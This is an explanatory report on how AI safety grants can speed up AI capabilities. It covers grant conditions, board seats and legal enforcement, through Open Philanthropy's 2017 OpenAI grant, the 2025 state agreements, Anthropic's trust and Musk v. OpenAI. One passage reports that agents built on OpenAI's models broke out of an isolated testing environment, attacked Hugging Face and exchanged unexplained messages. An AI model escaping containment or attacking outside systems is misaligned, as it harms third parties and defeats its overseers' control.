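# Vetting and Grant Conditions to Keep AI Safety Funding from Speeding Up AI

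## How a safety grant can speed up AI, and what a funder can do about it

The field of AI safety tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including the harm that could follow if a powerful system pursued goals nobody gave it. Researchers study how models go wrong, test them for dangerous abilities and advise governments. Charitable donors pay for much of the work done outside AI companies. But safety research draws on the same people, code and computers as capabilities work, which makes AI systems able to do more, so a safety grant can end up advancing capabilities.

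The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), which mainly spends the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $351 million in commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, and forecasts more than $1 billion for 2026. The others are much smaller. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and now also from Moskovitz, recommended $63 million of grants in its main 2026 round. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that also campaigns on AI, listed eight grants worth about $7 million for the same year.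 The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in small, speculative projects and made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million before its parent, EA Funds, replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026.

Some AI safety funding comes from the frontier AI companies, the few firms (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that build the most capable models. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the £27 million in the Alignment Project, a pooled fund run by the British government's AI Security Institute, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but by November it had not published a list of them. The ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* warns that companies have an incentive to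 prefer safety measures that also help their finances. Coefficient Giving, which now invests in some AI companies, has a similar concern about itself. Manifund reports that by default it gives the shares to a malaria charity, to keep its policy grants free of any financial interest.

### Why some funders care about speed

The worry is that AI capabilities will advance faster than safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a toy model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which safety research extends the range of systems that developers can build safely, while AI research as a whole extends the range they can build at all. Trouble starts when developers can build systems outside the safe range. Much safety research also depends on studying current models, and if progress doubles in speed, researchers get half as long to learn from each model before a successor replaces it.

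The remedy is usually called differential technological development, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for advancing protective technology ahead of dangerous technology. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models it as one company's choice of how to divide its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Slower capabilities research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of ability arrives. It also leaves the world exposed for longer at each level, so slowing down has a drawback even for someone who cares only about risk. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, still called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

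Plenty of people think faster is better. Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, argues that AI will bring medical advances and prosperity to billions of people now alive, and that technologies mostly become safer through use at scale, as planes, elevators and anaesthesia did. Barnett would accept a year's delay if it cut the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points. A decade's delay for one point would be a bad bargain, because nearly a billion people would die of illness and old age in the meantime. (Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day from all causes gives about 620 million over a decade. That is a good deal lower, but it hardly rescues the bargain.)

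Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a similar case with arithmetic. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing. If launching it now has a probability *x* of killing everyone, doing so raises average life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. This calculation compares launching now with never launching. If waiting lets safety work reduce *x*, a delay is often better in the model, typically one of less than ten years. For many parameter settings, the best plan is to move quickly to the threshold of superintelligence and then pause briefly before full deployment. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist, and a donor who cares mainly about future generations would reject that starting point.

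Whether a funder should guard against its grants speeding up AI therefore depends largely on how much risk an extra year of safety work removes. Barnett thinks it removes very little, and a funder who agrees has no reason to take precautions. A funder who thinks the year is valuable needs to know how its own grants might shorten the time available for that work.

### Four routes from a grant to faster AI

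A safety grant can speed up AI most directly by funding an organisation that builds it, as Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant funded OpenAI. Reserving the money for safety is a limited safeguard. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development and customers. If a donor pays for the safety share of such a pool, the company can move its own money to the other shares, and an outsider will struggle to find out whether it did.

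A safety grant can also speed up AI through capabilities spillover, a gain in capabilities from work with another purpose. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that would be rated highly. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano (2023) describes his work on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 as a step towards harder safety problems. He reasoned that researchers learn more about where a simple method fails once somebody has built it. RLHF also made models more useful, and some of the team later applied it to products. Christiano's "wild" guess is that this work and early language model training together brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

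Oliver Habryka, who now runs a grantmaking platform called Lightcone Commons, objected in the comments that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT led to something like $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. Christiano answered that ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and because people had not noticed how good the models already were. Christiano also thought that others would increasingly have developed RLHF anyway. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* disputes this, arguing that few researchers worked at the cutting edge before ChatGPT and that the market put little pressure on them. OpenAI paid for the work as an employer, so no grant was involved. But a foundation considering the same project in 2017 would have had to predict an effect that well-informed people still disagreed about five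 years later.

Some outputs of safety grants are useful to both safety researchers and AI developers from the start. Safety researchers use scores on a benchmark, a set of problems for testing AI models, to see how close a dangerous ability is, and developers use the same scores to see which training method works best. Forecasts of AI progress can warn governments and also encourage investors. A training environment, a simulated task where a model practises and receives a score, can expose bad behaviour or make the model better at the task. Coefficient Giving recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, partly to expand its benchmarking and data work. Epoch probably could not publish that work for policymakers without also making it available to AI companies.

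Finally, a grant gives someone a few years of training, contacts and reputation, which they take to their next job, and that job may speed up AI. Former Epoch AI staff, for instance, founded Mechanize, which makes training environments for AI developers. Funders also want people to move from AI companies into safety work. Coefficient Giving thinks many people now at frontier AI companies could do more good by starting safety projects, and it is looking for them.

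### Four tools and when they act

In screening, the funder checks the project, the applicant or the applicant's views before the award, and declines whatever looks too risky. Screening is the only tool that can stop a problem before any money moves, but it takes scarce staff time. Coefficient Giving has been reducing its checks to move faster. A typical grant there now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator, and the funder approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Moving this fast isn't necessarily careless, but it gives fewer people a chance to raise concerns.

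Limits on use are terms in the grant agreement that control how the results are used. They might cover who may see a set of test problems, whether a company may train on them, or what the recipient may publish. They apply during the grant and, if the agreement provides for it, afterwards.

Conditions on staff can require researchers to disclose outside work or avoid conflicts of interest during the grant. A post-employment condition applies after the funded work ends, for example by asking a researcher not to take certain jobs.

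Governance rights are powers over the organisation itself, such as a board seat, a veto or the right to appoint directors. A funder can use them during the grant, though they may expire before or after the funding ends. They let the funder respond to events that nobody foresaw at signing, provided its representative hears about them in time and has enough votes to act.

Spillover is hard for all four to handle. Once a researcher has published a technique, no later condition can undo that, so a funder has to catch the problem during screening or agree in advance to review what the recipient publishes.

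### How a grant works as a legal instrument

A funder can give general support, which the recipient may spend on anything within its mission, or a restricted gift, which is for a stated purpose only. Funders use both. For example, Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research offered money for single projects of six months to two years, and general support for existing research nonprofits. Organisations like general support because it lets them hire and plan, but it gives the funder little ground for complaint if they change direction within a broadly worded mission.

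A grant condition is any term the recipient must accept to receive or keep the money, and a clawback is a term that lets the funder recover money after a breach. US tax law requires one kind of clawback. When a private foundation (typically a charity funded by one family or company) gives to most bodies that are not public charities, it must exercise "expenditure responsibility". The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* sets out the steps. The foundation first looks into the recipient's history, managers and practices. An officer of the recipient then signs a promise to repay any money not used for the grant's purpose, report every year, make its books available to the foundation and not spend the money on lobbying or elections. If the recipient diverts money, the foundation should take reasonable steps to recover it and suspend further payments. A foundation that neglects these duties owes tax on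 the grant. In *Mannheimer Charitable Trust v. Commissioner*, the Tax Court ruled against a foundation whose documents lacked the required promises.

These rules do not cover grants to ordinary public charities, where the funder mostly has to rely on the grant agreement. They are also narrower than a funder worried about capabilities would want, because the repayment promise applies only to money spent on something other than the grant's purpose. A laboratory that spends the whole grant on the promised safety study, and learns along the way how to make its models better at programming, has not diverted any money. To recover money in that case, the funder would need a separate condition defining the unwanted result, and someone able to recognise it. Gan points out that cloud providers can see whether computers are training a model or serving customers, but that telling safety research from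 capabilities research is harder.

Holding money back is much easier than recovering it. In October 2026, for example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation because of the recipient's public statements, a dispute unrelated to capabilities. The donors declined to pay the remainder, as Manifund notes, but an earlier grant to the same person had already been paid. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*, which funds work on risks from advanced AI, may pay larger or longer projects in instalments, with later payments contingent on progress, and it requires regular updates on spending and milestones. A funder could also make instalments depend on how the grantee handles its results.

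The most common sanction is probably to let a grant run out and not make another, rather than to withdraw it, because this requires no special clause, proof of a breach or court case. Nobody seems to have counted how often it happens. It most affects organisations that depend on one donor. The reason for it can also be unclear to the recipient. Coefficient Giving says it expects to keep turning down many proposals, even good ones, so an organisation that loses its funding may never learn whether concerns about capabilities played a part.

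### Three questions for each case

The exact terms of the tool matter, because a grantee can promise to spend money on safety research without promising to avoid advancing capabilities.

The funder, a court, a tax authority or a board member might be able to enforce a grant condition, but sometimes nobody can. Even a right to enforce it may not restrain anyone if the holder cannot afford to use that right or finds out too late to use it.

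Strict terms can drive away careful researchers along with careless ones, and people whose views differ from the funder's may not apply. This problem probably grows as money becomes easier to find. EA Funds cites an estimate that new AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending, and expects good organisations to become scarcer than money. Applicants who dislike one funder's conditions will then find it easier to go to another funder, or they can go to the frontier AI companies, which are also hiring.

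## A board seat in return for money: Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory about fifteen months old, with pledges of roughly $1 billion from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other technology investors. That month Open Philanthropy (2017) announced that it would give OpenAI $30 million in general support, at $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with one other director.

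OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with this broader offer. Most of OpenAI's work at the time was capabilities research, which was part of the reason Open Philanthropy was interested. It wanted to be close to the few companies and laboratories that employed top researchers and were trying to build transformative AI, because it expected them to shape both technical safety work and the policy debate. It thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

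The grant page mentions no limit on capabilities work, no clawback and no control over what OpenAI could publish or release. Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews each year and a more thorough one after three years. It would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities, and how far the two organisations' leaders agreed about risk. It would also ask whether OpenAI still looked like one of the few groups likely to make progress towards transformative AI, a question on which rapid progress in capabilities would have counted as a reason to stay involved.

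Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisors in judging OpenAI to be one of the two leading laboratories, so some of that advice may well have come from OpenAI's own staff. Friendships like these can give a director better information than any formal report would, but they also make it harder for the director to say no.

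### What one director can do

A director receives the board's papers, attends its meetings and can question the chief executive, so a funder's representative on the board may learn of a plan long before outsiders do and have time to argue about it. Karnofsky also meant to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for fairly general things, namely research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research.

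If argument fails, a director can still vote, but needs three allies to carry a motion on a board of seven. The most important votes are probably on hiring or dismissing the chief executive and on choosing new directors. OpenAI had no shareholders, so its directors chose their own successors, and a persuasive member could influence the board's make-up for years after leaving.

A director owes loyalty to the organisation and its mission, not to the donor who arranged the seat. So Karnofsky could not properly share OpenAI's confidential plans with colleagues at Open Philanthropy or let them direct his votes.

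Venture capital investors usually get more than a board seat. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how they also get preferred shares, which often let them veto major corporate decisions, and how investors as a group often hold most of the votes. Open Philanthropy's published terms gave it a board seat but no veto. If the other directors outvoted Karnofsky, the funder's main remaining option was to decline to renew the grant.

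A board majority can also restructure the organization over a director's objection, for instance by creating a subsidiary with its own investors. And the board can't stop employees from leaving, which matters a great deal at an AI company because much of its value is in what its researchers know.

### OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2023

Altman and Musk were the only directors when OpenAI began. Musk left the board in 2018 and stopped giving money. Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and the technology executive Tasha McCauley joined that year.

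In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm to pay for computing power. The nonprofit's board kept control of it, and a cap limited what investors and employees could earn, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. This formally gave Karnofsky more power as a board member, because the board now governed a company as well as a charity. But Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, more than thirty times the Open Philanthropy grant, and OpenAI could now offer its staff something like start-up equity. Investors and employees now had a financial reason to resist a board that slowed the company down.

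Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to found Anthropic, a direct competitor. Open Philanthropy had expected its informal ties to OpenAI to help the partnership, but Karnofsky's relationship with Amodei led to the loss of its seat. Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher who had earlier worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year. Some observers have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her, but the published terms gave Open Philanthropy no right to name a replacement.

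By November 2023 the board had six members. On the 17th, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman. If one of the four had sided with Altman and Brockman, the six would have split three to three, so a single seat can matter.

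The decision lasted five days. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and Brockman and, according to the staff, promised jobs to everyone else who wanted to come. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. Sutskever said publicly that he regretted taking part. After two interim chief executives, Altman returned on 22 November under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

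Microsoft had no seat on the old board, and Fan and Nguyen report that it learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public did. But it had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, and it could offer the staff jobs. The episode did not test Open Philanthropy's grant, because Open Philanthropy no longer had a representative on the board. It is still the best available evidence of how much power formal control over an AI company gives, and it is pretty discouraging for a funder that hopes one vote will be enough, since even a majority could not keep its decision from being reversed. The board might have held out longer if it had explained itself better or lined up a successor whom the staff would accept.

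### Was the seat cheap?

In 2017 Open Philanthropy got a seat on OpenAI's board for a grant worth only about 3 per cent of OpenAI's pledged funds. Some people thought this was a bargain, but the blogger Ben Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else from the deal. He thought this was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined, which made the endorsement more conspicuous.

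Several readers disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the recruits it wanted, so it hardly needed a charity to make it respectable. Another noted that pledged money is not always available to spend, so $30 million might be a much larger share of OpenAI's actual budget than of its pledges. That is plausible, since Musk had given about $50 million by the time he left, according to Fan and Nguyen. Hoffman replied that a large grant would raise a different objection, because it would help expand an organisation that Hoffman believed was making AI more dangerous.

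Hoffman also worried less about people who already followed AI safety than about newcomers who would arrive a year later, see OpenAI listed among Open Philanthropy's safety grants, and take that as a recommendation. Other safety organisations depended on the same funder, so if they kept quiet about OpenAI's problems, newcomers might assume everyone agreed.

Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leadership as "highly value-aligned with us" on a page that OpenAI's staff reviewed before publication, which is hard to read as anything but an endorsement. A funder can stop paying an organisation much more easily than it can take back a recommendation. It is less clear how much this endorsement mattered. A later defender of the grant accepted that its main possible harm was an implied endorsement that drew safety-minded people into jobs at OpenAI, but doubted that the grant was responsible for most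 of those people being there.

Karnofsky defended the grant in a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, and he did not regard it as one of Open Philanthropy's worse grants. He thought OpenAI was probably more interested in the risks of advanced AI than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also called OpenAI's overall effect "highly debatable".

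It is difficult to establish what Karnofsky achieved on the board. One person who had reviewed the correspondence from the time and talked to Karnofsky about it wrote that he made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the rest of the leadership to spend time on them. The same person warned that it is hard to show what any one director changed. A good director may stop a bad proposal before it reaches a vote, leaving outsiders little evidence. Someone else recalled hearing from an Open Philanthropy researcher that the seat had led to improvements that a confidentiality agreement kept secret, but this account is second-hand and can't be checked. Open Philanthropy had set out to learn whether the partnership made a concrete difference, but the public still can't tell whether it did.

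Fan and Nguyen also argue that the seat narrowed the range of opinion on the board and put its independence in doubt. They link Karnofsky, Toner and McCauley to effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that produced much of the early concern about AI risk, and they see the three as a like-minded group. Some of this criticism would apply to any funder that wants a board to take a neglected risk seriously, because such a funder will naturally choose somebody who already does. But the shared ties were a practical weakness when Toner and McCauley voted to remove Altman, because critics could attribute the decision to ideology. A director with no ties to the movement would have been harder to dismiss in that way.

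### The terms that two states obtained in 2025

In 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's role in overseeing the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, could both object. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

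The timing helped them. In October 2024, investors had put $6.6 billion into OpenAI through convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares. According to Fan and Nguyen, the investors could take the money back or renegotiate the valuation if OpenAI did not complete a restructuring within two years. This deadline gave OpenAI a strong reason to reach a settlement.

After a year of review, both states agreed not to object to a revised plan. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, and the nonprofit stayed in control of it. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these rights:

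- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or create most kinds of new voting shares.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
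- The attorney general gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control or gives up its power to appoint directors.

California can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. It can also hire experts, at the nonprofit's expense, to examine any transaction that requires notice. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent. These terms are far stronger than anything Open Philanthropy published in 2017. The agreement settles who decides about safety and what they may take into account, but it doesn't restrict how capable OpenAI may make its models.

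We now have about a year of evidence on how well the terms work. *Update* (2026), from Not For Private Gain, a group of critics of the restructuring, reviews OpenAI's compliance. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up a model on many other occasions. He said that nobody had pushed back. This is much better evidence of influence than exists for Karnofsky's time on the board, and it became public only because Kolter had to testify under oath.

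The critics also found gaps in OpenAI's oversight. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents built on its models had broken out of an isolated testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had noticed in May that supposedly separate agents were exchanging messages, but did not understand what this meant. The critics could not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee. They found no sign that the committee, made up of part-time directors, had any dedicated staff. Every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the board of the company the nonprofit oversaw.

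OpenAI has since taken a step to address the overlap. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, has appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, so he should know what to ask. But a few directors without staff, however well qualified, still depend on the company for information about what it is doing.

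### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic instead gave the power to choose directors to people with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees who hold a special class of share with no economic value. The share lets them elect and remove a number of directors that would grow to a majority within four years. The trustees must also receive notice of certain major corporate actions. Anthropic's board chose the original trustees, including Christiano, and the trustees choose their own successors.

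The Trust took a long time to get its majority and soon lost it. According to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston, directors appointed by the Trust first outnumbered the others in April 2026. One of them resigned in May. The LessWrong contributor loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the seat was still empty in early October, which left three Trust appointees among six directors. Under the company's charter, the chief executive could normally break a tie. The unfilled vacancy left the Trust for about five months without the majority it was entitled to.

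Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 with the Trust's rights intact. Drawing on the final prospectus, Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the Trust elects four of the seven directors and a general shareholder vote elects the other three. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of that general vote, so the founders can fill those three seats alone. The Trust's share has no expiry date, but Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in that company for 90 days.

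Large investors in Anthropic got much less than a board seat, which suggests that companies don't give out seats in proportion to money. Amazon and Google own about 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of Anthropic's stock and have no general vote. Seven corporate buyers, including Google, paid $26 billion for more non-voting shares alongside the listing.

Anthropic's original design for the Trust, however, included "failsafe" provisions that let large enough majorities of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's October filing that the founders and employees together can still overrule the Trust. He also thinks it looks more like a body for general good governance than for AI safety. Its current members are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank,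 a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

For a funder worried about capabilities, the Trust's purpose is a bigger limitation than its membership. Anthropic argues that its safety research depends on building frontier models. It does not expect the trustees to interfere in ordinary commercial strategy, because their role is to handle extreme events, such as deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Even if the Trust worked perfectly, Anthropic would still make AI more capable every few months.

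### What a 3 per cent donor could have asked for

Open Philanthropy could not have obtained the states' terms in 2017, because those terms depended on the states' authority over charities and on OpenAI needing permission at the time. A trust like Anthropic's would not have added much, because OpenAI was already a nonprofit whose directors answered to no shareholders. Pressure from staff and investors overturned the board's decision in 2023, and a trust that appointed the same directors would have faced the same pressure.

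A funder that supplies a small share of the money can still get strong terms. The investors who bought OpenAI's notes in October 2024 supplied about 4 per cent of its $157 billion valuation, and they got a clawback tied to a complete change of legal structure. OpenAI needed their money badly. In 2017, according to the person who reviewed the old correspondence, Altman's approach was more like a friendly invitation, with no hard feelings if Open Philanthropy declined. The same person thought that without the grant OpenAI would have raised its next round sooner, or its other donors would have given more. Because Open Philanthropy was so easy to replace, OpenAI would probably have refused to give it a veto over restructuring.

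Open Philanthropy might still have got some smaller concessions. It was already paying in yearly instalments, so it could have made each payment depend on advance notice of any change to OpenAI's legal structure. It could have set aside part of the $30 million for staff who worked only for the two directors overseeing safety, the kind of support that critics found missing nine years later. It could also have asked for the right to nominate Karnofsky's replacement. OpenAI would have given up very little by agreeing to this in 2017, when the two organisations were on good terms. Without that right, Open Philanthropy had no published claim to a seat after 2021, two years before the board took its most important vote.

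## Whether a donor can enforce a purpose in court: Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk gave OpenAI more than Open Philanthropy did, and he too got no written limit on what OpenAI could do with the money. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, arguing that OpenAI had taken his gifts on the understanding that it would stay a nonprofit and share its technology openly. Musk lost in May 2026 because the jury found he had waited too long to sue. The judge's earlier rulings are more useful to a funder than the verdict, because in them she explained what kind of gift creates a legal duty and who may enforce it.

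### What Musk gave and what the founders told him

The fullest account of the gifts is in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the January 2026 ruling in which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial. Musk gave about $38 million, including quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for the rent on OpenAI's offices until September 2020. Some reports put the total at $44 million, and Fan and Nguyen's figure is higher. OpenAI's tax filings show about $133 million in donations from 2016 to 2020, so Musk supplied more than a quarter of the donations it received. On the same figures, Open Philanthropy's $30 million would be more than a fifth, far above its 3 per cent share of the pledges.

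The understanding dates from 2015, when Altman asked Musk for $30 million over five years. "Let's discuss governance. This is critical," Musk replied, adding that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later Altman described a "pure play" nonprofit that would develop AI safely and distribute it widely, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). OpenAI's founding certificate said it would seek to open-source its technology "for the public benefit when applicable", and the words "when applicable" left OpenAI a lot of discretion.

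By 2017 the founders thought they would need far more capital than donors could provide. Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, while the others leaned towards a for-profit affiliate. That September Musk told them either to leave and do something on their own or to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman answered the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance. In November, though, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he didn't want to say they were committed, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (By a b-corp he meant a for-profit company with a social mission.)

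Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 but kept paying the organization's rent. Altman sent him a term sheet for the for-profit arm that August and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. In his only recorded response, Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. After creating it, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into it. The judge saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk about this transfer or about the details of the cap on investors' profits.

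In March 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an internal email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He wrote that he couldn't imagine they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

### When a gift creates a trust

Musk's lawsuit began with 26 claims, and two against OpenAI reached the jury, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Unjust enrichment means keeping a benefit at someone else's expense when fairness requires giving it back. Musk had also claimed breach of an implied contract, but he dropped that claim in October 2025 when the judge made him choose between it and unjust enrichment.

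A charitable trust exists when someone holds property under a duty to use it for a charitable purpose. The donor must intend to create that duty. California courts take much of their guidance from the *Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of the law that legal scholars and judges periodically revise. Under its third edition, a gift to a hospital for medical research creates a charitable trust, but a gift for the hospital's general purposes does not. The hospital must still use a general gift for its charitable work, but it has much more freedom to decide how.

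OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had given without restrictions of this sort, and pointed out that its tax filings and audited accounts recorded no donations with them. Musk answered that he had given on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source.

The judge thought there was enough evidence on both sides to need a trial. She also rejected the idea that a donor must add something to the charity's existing mission. A gift to a research hospital for medical research creates a trust even though such research is already central to the hospital, so a gift requiring a nonprofit, open-source laboratory to stay that way could create one too. This suggests that funders may need only one clear sentence in a grant letter. But she did not find that Musk had written or spoken such a sentence. In March 2025, when she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial, she had called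 the existence of a trust "a toss-up", as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. She said then that if there was a trust, the balance "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs".

Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor at Delaware Law School, was more sceptical. She told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract can't stop a nonprofit from becoming a business, just as a parent can't choose a grown child's career. That is probably the safer assumption for anyone making a general support grant.

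Even a complete win for Musk would not have slowed capabilities work. A nonprofit can train powerful models, as OpenAI did, and publishing them openly would have helped other developers catch up. The judge repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing about AI safety because the case was about the terms of a gift.

### Who may sue over a broken restriction

Traditionally, only a state's attorney general could sue a charity in the United States for misusing a gift. This rule spares charities lawsuits from every disappointed supporter, but attorneys general have many charities to watch and can choose which cases to pursue. California's attorney general declined to join Musk's suit in April 2025, but negotiated separate terms with OpenAI later that year.

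California's Supreme Court widened the rule in 1964, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*. It allowed suits by people with a "sufficient special interest" in a charitable trust, such as its trustees, partly because the attorney general could not do all the enforcing alone. The second edition of the Restatement excluded the settlor, the person who creates a trust, from those who can sue, but the third edition added the settlor in 2012.

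The most useful precedent for a grantmaker is *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005). A donor endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, to support basic research. If UCLA failed to meet the conditions, the money was to go to the university's San Francisco campus or to another California medical school. UCLA hired somebody who, in the donor's view, didn't qualify, and a California appeals court let the donor sue.

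OpenAI argued that no California court had adopted the Restatement's new rule, and that a donor needed some right to get the property back in order to sue. Gonzalez Rogers disagreed, noting that the donor in L.B. would never have got the money back either. She held that Musk could sue both as the settlor and because he had a special interest in how OpenAI carried out the trust's purpose. Her reasoning is thorough, but other courts don't have to follow it, because she is a federal trial judge interpreting California law. A donor in another state may find the old rule still in force.

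OpenAI also argued that Musk had no legal interest left in his donations because he had made them through intermediaries. He first used YC.org, which passed on donations before OpenAI had its own charitable tax status, and later used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and can recommend where the money goes, but the fund owns it and can ignore the advice. OpenAI relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, in which a federal appeals court rejected a donor's suit over the fees his donor-advised fund charged. The judge found that case different because Musk was suing the charity that received the money over the terms of the gift. She worried that OpenAI's rule would leave a great many charitable trusts with no one to enforce them.

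Giving through a donor-advised fund did not prevent the court from hearing Musk's case, but it did weaken the case, because such funds tell donors that they cannot attach material conditions to grants. A funder who wants conditions would do better to sign an agreement with the recipient and pay it directly.

### Three weeks of evidence and one question

The trial began in Oakland in late April 2026. OpenAI's lawyers asked every witness to name a specific restriction on Musk's donations. None could, including Musk's financial adviser and his chief of staff, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes. Musk acknowledged that no contract set the terms. "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he testified, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reported. He said he had relied on the founding mission and on reading the corporate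 charter.

OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury in closing that Musk was "the witness whom no document and no other witness corroborates", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. This was an overstatement, since the emails from 2017 show him insisting on a nonprofit. But the evidence rested mostly on tone and memory, and memories had faded. The Ringer (2026) quotes a count of between 150 and 200 times that witnesses said they did not remember something, nearly always on Musk's side.

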